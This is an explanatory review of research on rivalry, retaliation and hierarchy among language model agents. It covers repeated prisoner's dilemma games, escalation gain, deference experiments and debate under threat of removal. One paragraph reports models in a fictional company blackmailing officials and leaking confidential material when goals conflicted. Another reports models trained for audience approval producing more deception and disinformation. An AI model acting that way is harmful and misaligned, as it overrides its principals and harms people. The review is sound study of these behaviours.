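# Status competition and tit-for-tat escalation among language model agents

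## Language model agents, repeated games and what counts as escalation

A language model is a program that continues text. A language model agent is a language model that developers run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can also take actions such as editing files, sending messages, placing orders or posting on a forum. More and more of these agents work in shared environments, which are systems, markets, forums or simulated worlds where one agent's actions change what others can see or do. Researchers have begun to study whether agents in these environments behave like rivals by seeking status, retaliating and escalating conflicts. Status means standing in a group, shown by who defers to whom or by a public score. Words such as "rivalry" and "hostility" describe the agents' behavior without implying anything about feelings.

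Much of the evidence comes from repeated games, which are small contests with fixed payoffs that experimenters first used to study people. To interpret this evidence, readers need to know how agents and the games work and what counts as escalation.

### How an agent works

In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues divide an agent into the model and the "harness", the ordinary code that builds the model's input, runs its tools and keeps its records. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

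*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before a final message ends the turn. When the user writes again, the harness sends the model the entire history, including tool calls.

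A language model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model as a function *f*(*p*) → *a*, which takes a prompt and returns an answer, and whose parameters stay the same afterwards. Everything an agent "remembers" about another agent is therefore text in its context, the text the model is given to produce its next output. Suppose agent B insulted agent A forty messages ago. If A's harness still sends the full log, the model receives the insult word for word. If the harness has cut that passage and no trace of it survives elsewhere, the next output cannot depend on it.

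Agents can also fall between these two cases, depending on how they are engineered. Context windows are finite, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills, so an old insult may remain in the context but have less effect. Codex replaces its history with a shorter one once the history passes a threshold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its own history, keeping details such as design decisions and unresolved bugs. Agents can also write notes to a file and read them back in a later session. Each of these steps could change a quarrel. A summary might keep the fact that another agent deleted some tests but omit the apology that followed, or a note might carry the complaint into a session that has no other record of it.

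So the same model can look vindictive in one harness and forgetful in another. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that an agent's behaviour depends on its setting and history of interaction as well as the model, and that studying the model alone will miss much of it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The game that experimenters use most often to study retaliation has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). Defecting gets a player more points whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason,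 each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have had by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried the game in early 1950, on two colleagues who played it a hundred times in a row. When the game is repeated, a move can reward or punish an earlier one. Because R is more than half of T + S (3 against 2.5), two players also do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

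Four rules for repeated play are common. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Generous tit-for-tat* does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects. *Always defect* defects in every round. The differences between the rules are easiest to see after a single defection. The table gives the scores when each rule plays against a player who defects in round three of ten and cooperates in every other round, whatever the rule does.

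| Rule | Response to the lapse | Its score | Other player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defects once, in round four | 29 | 29 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, when it forgives | None | 27 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | Defects in rounds four to ten | 41 | 11 |
| Always defect | None; it defects throughout | 46 | 1 |

The harsh rules score higher here only because this opponent never retaliates. Over ten rounds, two players who always defect earn 10 points each, and two who play tit-for-tat earn 30 each.

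Tit-for-tat owes its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament. It won, and then won a second tournament against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has slipped since. In a mid-2000s tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design it finished fourteenth of fifty, and a single mistaken move can set two tit-for-tat players defecting in turn for a long time. Generous tit-for-tat is one remedy. How generous should it be? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula for the share of defections to forgive: the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). Above that share, stingier players start to profit from the generosity. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the answer is one third. (The entry itself prints 25 per cent, which does not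 follow from its formula.)

Experimenters have applied all this to language models with few changes. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.2 in ten-round games with the payoffs above, with 30 runs per condition. Each model plays against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and in separate runs two agents with the same configuration play each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen fixed opponents, including grim trigger and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives 10 per cent of defections. A fixed opponent follows the same rule whichever model it faces, so differences in play come from the models.

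Fixed opponents also help to distinguish motives, at least roughly. An agent that defects against a constant cooperator cannot be retaliating, because the other player has never defected. An agent that cooperates with the cooperator and defects against a constant defector is responding to its opponent's behaviour. But if the prompt states the number of rounds, defecting in the last one is a safe gain because nobody can punish it, so a late defection may be calculated rather than retaliatory. A recorded defection may also be a parsing failure. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which uses the same ten-round game, records a defection whenever the software cannot read a valid move in the model's reply after one retry. This is a reasonable way to avoid losing data, but a garbled answer and a hostile one can look identical in the results.

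### Competition, rivalry, retaliation, mirroring, escalation

Discussions of agents "fighting" tend to conflate five things that need separate evidence. Two coding agents might, for example, share a repository with a public scoreboard that counts each agent's accepted changes.

*Competition set by the task* is the mildest kind. For example, two agents may submit fixes for the same bug when the maintainer can accept only one. They compete because the task was set up that way, and neither needs to consider who the other is.

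*Rivalry* is conduct aimed at doing better than a particular other, even at some loss to oneself. For example, an agent might leave its own work unfinished to file objections against another agent's changes, and so stay ahead on the scoreboard with a lower total than it could have had. The prisoner's dilemma cannot distinguish rivalry from self-interest, because defecting both raises a player's own score and puts it level with or ahead of the other player. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to offer something like a choice between 3 points each and 2 for oneself with 0 for the other. A selfish agent would take the 3 points, while a rivalrous one would accept 2 to finish ahead.

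*Retaliation* is a harmful or selfish move in response to an earlier one. For example, agent A reverts B's change, and B then reverts A's. *Mirroring* means matching the other party's tone or conduct, good or bad. If A writes a curt review, B writes a curt reply, but if A's review is friendly, so is B's reply. In the two-move game the two overlap, because tit-for-tat copies every move and its copied defections are also reprisals. When agents use language, either can easily occur without the other. An agent can politely revert a colleague's work, or trade rude remarks with the colleague without changing any files.

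*Escalation* is a sequence in which each reply is harsher than the act it answers. For example, agent A calls agent B's patch careless, B answers that A does not understand the codebase, A reverts the patch, and B deletes A's branch. A single sharp reply is not escalation, and neither is a long exchange of equally harsh ones. The standard game is also poorly suited to studying escalation, because it has no move harsher than defection. Players can only defect more often or for longer, as a strategy called *gradual* does when it punishes each new offence with a longer run of defections. Evidence of escalation therefore has to come mostly from settings where agents can vary how harsh each act is, such as through the tone of a message or the amount of a fine.

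### The gain of an exchange

Most of what matters about a growing quarrel is its gain, *k*, which is the hostility of each reply divided by that of the act before it. If the opening act has hostility *H*, the level after *n* replies is *H* × *k*ⁿ. When *k* is below 1, the quarrel dies out; at 0.8, hostility falls to about a tenth of its starting level in ten replies. When *k* is exactly 1, hostility stays constant, which is tit-for-tat. When *k* is above 1, hostility grows; at 1.2, it increases about sixfold in ten replies. Small differences in gain matter more in longer exchanges. A gain of 1.01 adds about 10 per cent over ten replies, which nobody would notice, but multiplies the starting level about 145 times over five hundred.

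The two agents can have different gains. If A answers with 1.5 times the hostility it receives and B with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies hostility by 0.9, and the quarrel fades even though A always returns more than it receives. If two copies of A interact, each pair of replies multiplies hostility by 2.25. Escalation therefore depends on both agents, and a result for two identical agents does not carry over to pairs of different agents.

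At least one experiment has measured this gain in people. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's finger. Each was told to apply exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. A motor began each trial with a push of 0.25 newtons, and the force then rose by an average of 38 per cent per turn, which is a *k* of about 1.38 and roughly a thirteenfold rise over the eight turns. In further tests, twelve more people pressed too hard when matching a force with their own finger but did much better when they controlled the force through a joystick. This suggests that the force escalates because the brain discounts sensations it can predict from its own movements.

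The participants in that experiment had no reason to be angry. Both sides aimed at a gain of 1, matching the force they had received, but overshot because they misjudged their own force. This bias concerned physical force, so the result gives no reason to think that language models share it. It does show that growth in an exchange does not by itself prove that either side has a hostile purpose.

The measure has weaknesses when the harm is verbal. Force in newtons has a true zero, so ratios between forces are meaningful, but a hostility rating of 4 out of 5 is not obviously twice a rating of 2. Rating scales also have a maximum, and once both agents reach it, the measured gain drops to 1 and a quarrel that is still getting worse will look stable.

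### Three explanations to test against

If agents in an experiment behave in a way that looks like rivalry, their behavior has at least three possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

The most mundane explanation for hostile play is that the prompt encouraged it. Experimenters often assign an agent a persona (a character or role), and a prompt that describes a ruthless trader facing an opponent partly determines the result. Experimenters can check for this by changing the wording while keeping the game fixed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* varies the format of the persona, the framing of the game's instructions, and the format in which the agent receives its memory of past rounds, all without changing the payoffs. If hostile play appears under some wordings and disappears under others, the experiment has shown an effect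 of the wording.

The model may instead be imitating human text. Its training data contain many feuds, so once a quarrel begins in the context, the model may continue it the way quarrels usually continue. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that models will behave about as people do, and the evidence is against that prediction. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human results from several classic games. Studies of people in prisoner's dilemmas report cooperation rates between 0.20 and 0.50. None of the models fell in that range; each either cooperated far more or did not cooperate at all. People also tend to cooperate less over repeated rounds, and only three of the twelve models reproduced that decline. A simple learning algorithm that does not use language cooperated in 0.42 of rounds,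 well inside the human range.

This counts against the idea that models copy the average laboratory subject. They may still imitate something else, such as game theory textbooks, advice columns or novels about scheming machines, but that is much harder to test. Even a closer match with human subjects would not settle whether models imitate people, because the learning algorithm matched them too. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider research on model behaviour that human-like performance on a test does not establish that the human capacity lies behind it. Even if rivalry between models comes from imitation, its effects on the other agent are just as real.

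The remaining possibility is that the model is pursuing its task and the other agent is in the way. van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models had harmless business goals, the power to send email and access to sensitive information in a fictional company. When the company's direction conflicted with those goals, some models from every developer in the test resorted to harmful acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material. The targets were people and the company, but the same logic applies to another agent that holds a file lock or keeps undoing the model's work. Testing this explanation requires a different experiment from changing the wording. The experimenter gives the agent another route to its goal and checks whether it then leaves the other party alone. If it keeps doing harm that no longer gains it anything,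 the task does not fully explain its behavior.

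## Whether agents form hierarchies and try to outrank each other

One way to detect a hierarchy is to see who defers to whom. In 1972 the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues put enlisted Air Force men in pairs and asked them whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each man chose, saw his partner's choice and chose again. All of them held the same rank, but the experimenters led some to believe that their partner outranked them. Those men changed their answers more often, although rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles. According to expectation states theory, on which the experiment was based, people quickly form expectations of each other's competence from characteristics such as rank, job or gender, and these expectations determine who leads and who defers.

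*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted the experiment to language models. Two model instances read the same film review and rated its sentiment from 0 to 1. The prompt then introduced them to each other, described each one's standing in most conditions, and showed both ratings. Each model could keep or revise its rating. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved by more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Each of the six conditions had about 500 pairs.

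| Models | Status in the prompt | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
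| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Two copies of the same model formed a clear hierarchy when the prompt gave them one. In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, such as a PhD and long experience, the gap between the partners was 6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was 35 points when the prompt called one model the senior expert and team leader, called the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgement took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models treated this wording as an instruction about how to weigh two answers.

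The mixed pairs are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, deferred in about 78 per cent of trials whether the prompt made it junior or equal, and in 74 per cent when it was senior. When status and capability conflicted, both models deferred about 75 per cent of the time. Barkett suggests that the models implicitly sense which of them is more capable, and that a title cannot override this. But GPT-4.1-nano, the stronger model, deferred just as often as its partner in the equal and no-status conditions, when it should have deferred less if it recognised that its partner was weaker. The prompt templates in the thesis also give the partner's credentials without naming its model, so the only direct sign of the partner's ability was a single number.

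A more mundane explanation is that two copies of a model often give a review the same rating, which leaves neither anything to defer on. Different models disagree more often, so they have more chances to defer. The status text may also have had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo. Neither possibility affects the clearest result from the mixed pairs, which is that the senior title cut GPT-4.1-nano's deference from 76 to 37 per cent. A title can therefore make a model less likely to revise its answer. But neither model could raise its own rank, so the experiment measures obedience to a hierarchy and cannot show whether models would try to climb one.

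### Giving up points to stay ahead

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose between scoring more and finishing ahead of a peer, which they describe as a test of envy-like preferences. The system prompt announces a 100-point evaluation, and the model then picks one of four options, each of which assigns points to itself and to the peer. In one version, option A gives the model 5 points and the peer 7, B gives them 4 and 2, C gives 1 and −1, and D gives −3 and −5.

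The game has three turns. In the first, the model chooses without information about its standing. In the second, it reads that the peer is ahead or behind, by a small or a large margin, and may switch its choice. In the third, it sees the peer's choice, which the experimenters assign, and may switch again. Combining the four reports of standing, four peer choices and 56 pairings gives 896 conversations for each set of payoffs.

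Ramamoorthy and colleagues compute three scores from 0 to 1 for each choice. In effect, these measure what share of its own available points the model gives up, how close it comes to the largest possible lead, and how far it reduces the peer's points. The paper calls the first score self-interest, but by its formula the score rises as the model gives up more points. Option A scores zero on all three. Option B gives up one of eight possible points, so it scores 1/8 on the first measure. It scores 1 on the second and 5/12 on the third.

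Option A gives a model five points and the other player seven, while option B gives it four and the other player two. A model maximizing only its own points would therefore choose A, but B puts it ahead of the other player. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn. Claude justified B partly as a positive-sum outcome, even though A gives out twelve points in total and B only six. GPT-5-mini was more direct in one transcript, rejecting A because it would end up behind. Mistral Small also favoured B and explained this as fairness. Ramamoorthy and colleagues class it as the most cooperative model, which is hard to reconcile with the payoffs.

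Other models behaved differently. Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive, switching to options that hurt both the peer and itself. Grok 3 mini mostly tried to raise its own score, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to what the peer did. In one transcript, Qwen3-30B began with A and switched to C after an aggressive move by the peer, losing four points by doing so. The paper calls this spite, but it could equally be retaliation, since the peer had been aggressive first. Comparisons between the three sets of payoffs mean little because the printed numbers do not match their labels. For instance, the paper says that a higher score brings a bigger lead in the "increasing gap" set, but in the printed table the lead grows as the model's own score falls.

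The models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to their choices. According to Ramamoorthy and colleagues, the models mostly denied envious behaviour when asked directly. Yet on an adapted envy questionnaire, with items about how hard it is to bear a more intelligent rival, their average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most hostile answers, calling a rival's success infuriating, but adapted to the payoffs in the game. Llama 4 Maverick gave moderate ratings but played the most harshly. The ratings probably reflect the questionnaire's wording more than any stable preference, because asking a model to reflect on an item about bitterness encourages a bitter reply.

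Choosing B is rivalry in behavioural terms, because the model accepts a loss to finish ahead. But the prompt announces an evaluation and shows a competitor's points next to the model's own, so a model could reasonably infer that the evaluator will rank the two and that B is the better answer to the test. Claude's explanation supports this reading, since it described a small lead as reasonable in a competitive evaluation. The experiment has no condition that keeps the payoffs but states that only the model's own total counts. If models still chose B under that condition, the case for rivalry would be much stronger.

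### Debate under threat of removal

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, made the competitive cue explicit and compared it with a control. In an ordinary multi-agent debate, agents propose answers in rounds and read all earlier proposals before each new one. In the competitive version, the prompt also included statements that the debate was zero-sum, that only one agent could win, and that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. It also instructed agents to put completing the task first. The agents had neutral names and no personas. The smaller group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

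A language model graded the answers for flattery, inflammatory tone, personal attacks and puffery (boasts that nobody can verify). The over-competition score in the table summarises these behaviours. Only the first task has correct answers. The other two ask for research proposals and persuasive essays, so Ma and colleagues checked the factual claims in those.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat plus fair judge |
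|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Puffery, or self-promotion, rose the most among the threatened agents, followed by inflammatory tone and then personal attacks. The effect was far larger on the open-ended tasks, where no correct answer could settle the argument. The share of persuasion debates that drifted off topic rose from 15 to 81 per cent, while the fall in accuracy on search questions was small by comparison.

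The fair judge was an extra agent that scored each proposal after every round and suggested improvements. It reduced competitive behaviour on all three tasks and restored some of the lost factuality, but accuracy on the search questions halved, from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. A biased judge, which favoured certain agents whatever they wrote, led to flattery instead.

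In another version, the agents voted on which proposal was worst. This also reduced competitive behaviour in the debate itself, but the statements agents made with their votes became more aggressive as the rounds went on and agents dropped out. In more of these statements, agents expressed a desire to win or blamed an opponent to protect themselves. This is one of the few signs of growing hostility in the research on rank, though the pressure on the remaining agents may also have grown.

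After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, and asked why it had been so competitive. o3 blamed the rules in 7 per cent of cases when told it had won and 86 per cent when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite pattern, with 42 per cent after a win and 2 per cent after a loss. The explanations changed with the announced result even though the debate record was the same, so they are weak evidence about what caused the behaviour.

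Competitive pressure during training could have longer-lasting effects than a threat in a prompt, which can be deleted. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, although a relative increase of that size can start from a low base. These increases occurred even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The reported harm falls on audiences rather than on competing sellers or candidates, so the results do not show rivalry.

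### Rank assigned by a role

Many multi-agent systems give agents job titles without stating whose judgement takes precedence. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested six models in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In one test, an agent tried to persuade its partner. In another, it made a request that models should refuse, though some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. A GPT-5 judge decided whether each attempt succeeded.

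Higher-ranking agents succeeded slightly more often with every model. The persuasion rate rose by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points when the persuader held the senior role, for example from 25.0 to 30.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 15.7 to 18.2 per cent for GPT-5. Compliance with unsafe requests rose by 2.0 to 3.7 points. These gaps are close to the 6 points in Barkett's pilot and far below the 35 points that followed an explicit statement of authority, so a job title seems to have only a weak effect.

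The influence of rank weakened slightly during conversations. Qwen's gap in persuasion between ranks shrank from 5.9 points at turn five to 5.1 at turn fifteen. Within a model family, larger models generally showed smaller gaps. Vijjini and colleagues also described the effect in the prompt and asked models not to show it. GPT-5's gap almost vanished, but persuasion also fell below 2 per cent for both ranks. The instruction appears to have made GPT-5 resist persuasion in general, rather than only removing a bias towards authority.

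In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes the effect to training on human conversations, whose dynamics the models copy. Some details support this explanation. With GPT-4.1, for instance, the senior speaker used "we" more and "I" less, as leaders do in human groups. But the models did not reproduce every human pattern. People of lower status tend to adapt their style to their superiors, whereas in these conversations the difference between ranks in how much they adapted was not statistically significant.

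A harsher hierarchy produced openly hostile language. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) modelled a simulation on the Stanford Prison Experiment, the 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. One agent played a guard with orders to keep control, and the other played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine, and automatic classifiers scored each message for toxicity, harassment and violence. The researchers dropped two of the five models because those models kept mixing up their roles. A later version (Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-4.1, bringing the total to 2,400 conversations, of which the researchers analysed 1,600.

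In the 2024 results, the guard's persona had the largest effect. Compared with a guard whose personality the prompt left blank, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner added 10 points. With a peaceful prisoner, the guard's own share of toxic messages rose by 7 points. Hostile messages also appeared when both personas were blank, so hostility does not require an abusive persona, although a prison guard with orders to keep control is not a neutral role.

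Hostility between the two agents usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined, whereas it should have grown if they had been provoking each other. Campedelli and colleagues also used Granger tests to check whether one agent's hostility scores helped to predict the other's next score. In each scenario, at most a quarter of conversations gave a significant result, and the researchers conclude that the agents' hostility was not driven by action and reaction. With only nine or ten messages from each side, though, the tests could easily miss a real effect. A quarter is also well above the 5 per cent or so expected by chance, so there may have been a weak reaction in some scenarios. Still, the conversations look more like a guard playing a part than mutual escalation.

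### Unequal attention when agents choose collaborators

Rank can also emerge from many small choices about whom to listen to. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let networks of 100 agents form while the agents answered questions or debated. Each network had two types of agent, which differed in model or system prompt. At each step, one agent sent another a message meant to persuade it to connect, and the recipient decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to give the connection.

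The resulting networks showed preferential attachment, meaning that types of agent which already had many connections attracted more. Part of this is built into the protocol. The software that proposes connections picks a type as the receiver with probability

*P* = (*d* + *n*δ) / (*D* + *N*δ)

where *d* is the communication that the type has received so far, *n* is the number of its agents, *D* and *N* are the totals for the whole network, and δ is a constant that keeps newcomers from being shut out. Suppose that a type makes up 10 of 20 agents and has received 45 of 60 units of communication. With δ = 1, its probability is 55/80, or 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if only numbers counted. So a popular type would meet more partners even if every agent valued all messages equally. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify the rule on the grounds that real agents cannot see the whole network.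 The agents' own decisions determine how much weight each meeting then adds.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that each type's share of communication converges to a fixed level, assuming that the average dynamics have a single stable equilibrium. Under that assumption, an early lead doesn't affect the final shares, which depend on the rules of the network and on how agents of each type value each other's messages.

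Within a model family, the stronger agents (newer or larger models) usually became more central, but with some role prompts, weaker agents became central and stronger ones stayed at the edge. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect. It was harmful because false claims from central agents spread to more of the network. Strengthening preferential attachment improved the group's accuracy when capable agents were central, and weakening it helped when they were not. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes the loop behind both cases, in which the network shapes the text in each agent's context and the agents' responses then reshape the network.

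These networks show that a hierarchy can form without any agent seeking a high position. The agents did promote themselves in their messages, but only because the prompt instructed them to be persuasive.

### Seeking status or responding to cues

The evidence favours the view that models are responding to cues in the prompt. The largest effects followed prompts that stated who was in charge, threatened the loser with removal or described an abusive guard. Prompts that gave only a job title or a list of credentials had effects of a few percentage points. This pattern fits models following instructions and conventions, since an independent drive for status should appear even when the prompt does not mention rank.

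A few results might show agents seeking status unprompted. In *neuralFOMO*, some models gave up a point to finish ahead before receiving any information about their standing, but it was already clear to them that they were in an evaluation. The ordinary debates in the Hunger Game study are a cleaner case, because slight puffery appeared even though nothing threatened the agents. However, boasting is common in persuasive writing, so it may have nothing to do with rank.

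A better test would give agents a job in which rank is visible but brings no benefit, and require them to give something up to gain it. None of these experiments did this. Most were also too short for an agent to build up standing that it might then defend, such as karma on Moltbook, a social network for agents, or a reputation score in a repeated game. For people who run such systems, whether agents compete unprompted or only on cue may matter less than it seems, because leaderboards and job titles are common there and can act as cues.

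## Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games

Most experiments on rank give an agent little chance to respond to what its partner has just done, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player sees the other's last move and can punish, overlook or reward it in the next round. Researchers can therefore observe how a model treats a partner who has defected against it, and what leads the model to cooperate again.

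### Four numbers that describe a strategy

Each round has four possible outcomes, written with the player's own move first: CC (both cooperated), CD (the player cooperated and the partner defected), DC (the reverse) and DD (both defected). A strategy that depends only on the previous round consists of an opening move and a probability of cooperating after each outcome.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
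|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one time in three | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1.

A low number after CD indicates retaliation. A number above zero there indicates some forgiveness, since the player sometimes cooperates right after its partner has defected against it. A number above zero after DD is also a sign of forgiveness, because the player sometimes cooperates after both have defected. The DC column shows what a player does after it has defected and its partner has cooperated. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in this column. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, while grim trigger keeps defecting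 and earns 5 points each time its partner cooperates.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, turn these probabilities into two measures. The *conditional cooperation drop* is the chance of cooperating after CC minus the chance after CD. It is 1 for tit-for-tat, 2/3 for the generous version in the table, and 0 for a player who always cooperates or always defects. A negative value means the player cooperates more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. *Regime discrimination* is a model's cooperation rate against generous opponents minus its rate against extortionate ones.

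The opponents are also four-number strategies. The strong extortioner opens with a defection, cooperates 69 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 54 per cent after exploiting its partner, and never cooperates after its partner has defected. The strongly generous opponent opens with cooperation and always cooperates after its partner has cooperated. After its partner has defected, it cooperates 18 per cent of the time if it had cooperated itself and 36 per cent if both had defected. Each opponent also has a milder version. Every model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent.

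| Model | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder about the long run | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Qwen3 retaliated almost as reliably as tit-for-tat, whereas Llama cooperated more after its partner had exploited it. A reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total barely changed Qwen3's retaliation, but it kept the model cooperating with generous partners. Without the reminder, Qwen3 often treated the partner's chance of cooperating, *p*, as fixed in its reasoning. Cooperating then earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, which is always more. This calculation leaves out how defecting now affects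 *p* in later rounds.

Jung and colleagues describe models that fail to retaliate as passively compliant and easy to exploit, but a player who doesn't retaliate can earn more than one who does. The published probabilities imply that a player who always cooperates with the strong extortioner earns about 1.9 points per round in the long run, while the extortioner earns about 3.7. A tit-for-tat player soon gets stuck in mutual defection with the same opponent and earns 1 point per round. Refusing extortion therefore reduces the extortioner's score but also the player's own. The two measures describe how reciprocal a model is rather than how well it plays.

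### What one mistake costs

Retaliation also punishes accidents. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have been cooperating and A defects by mistake in round three.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | D | C | D |
| A's score | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's score | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

B copies A's accidental defection in round four, A copies B's retaliation in round five, and the two keep alternating. Each player now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

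Only another mistake can stop the alternation. At any moment, one player is about to cooperate and the other is about to defect. If the mistake turns the defection into cooperation, both players cooperate and the feud is over. If it turns the cooperation into a defection, both defect, and they go on defecting until a further mistake restarts the alternation. When mistakes are rare and equally likely for both players, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average is

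¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

which is also what two players would earn by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer delays the decline but does not change this average.

Forgiveness solves the problem, and the limit of one third given earlier comes from asking when a partner would start to exploit it. Let *g* be the chance of forgiving a defection. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains *T* − *R* immediately. In the next round it loses *R* − *S* with probability 1 − *g*. Defecting once does not pay as long as

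*T* − *R* ≤ (1 − *g*)(*R* − *S*), or *g* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives *g* ≤ 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A partner who always defects earns *gT* + (1 − *g*)*P* per round, which is at most *R* if *g* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*) = 1/2. Meeting both limits therefore requires *g* ≤ 1/3.

If both players forgive one defection in three, their alternating retaliation has a one-in-three chance of ending in each round, so it lasts three rounds on average. At a forgiveness rate of 10 per cent, it lasts an average of ten rounds.

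### From an unforgiving GPT-4 to differences between developers

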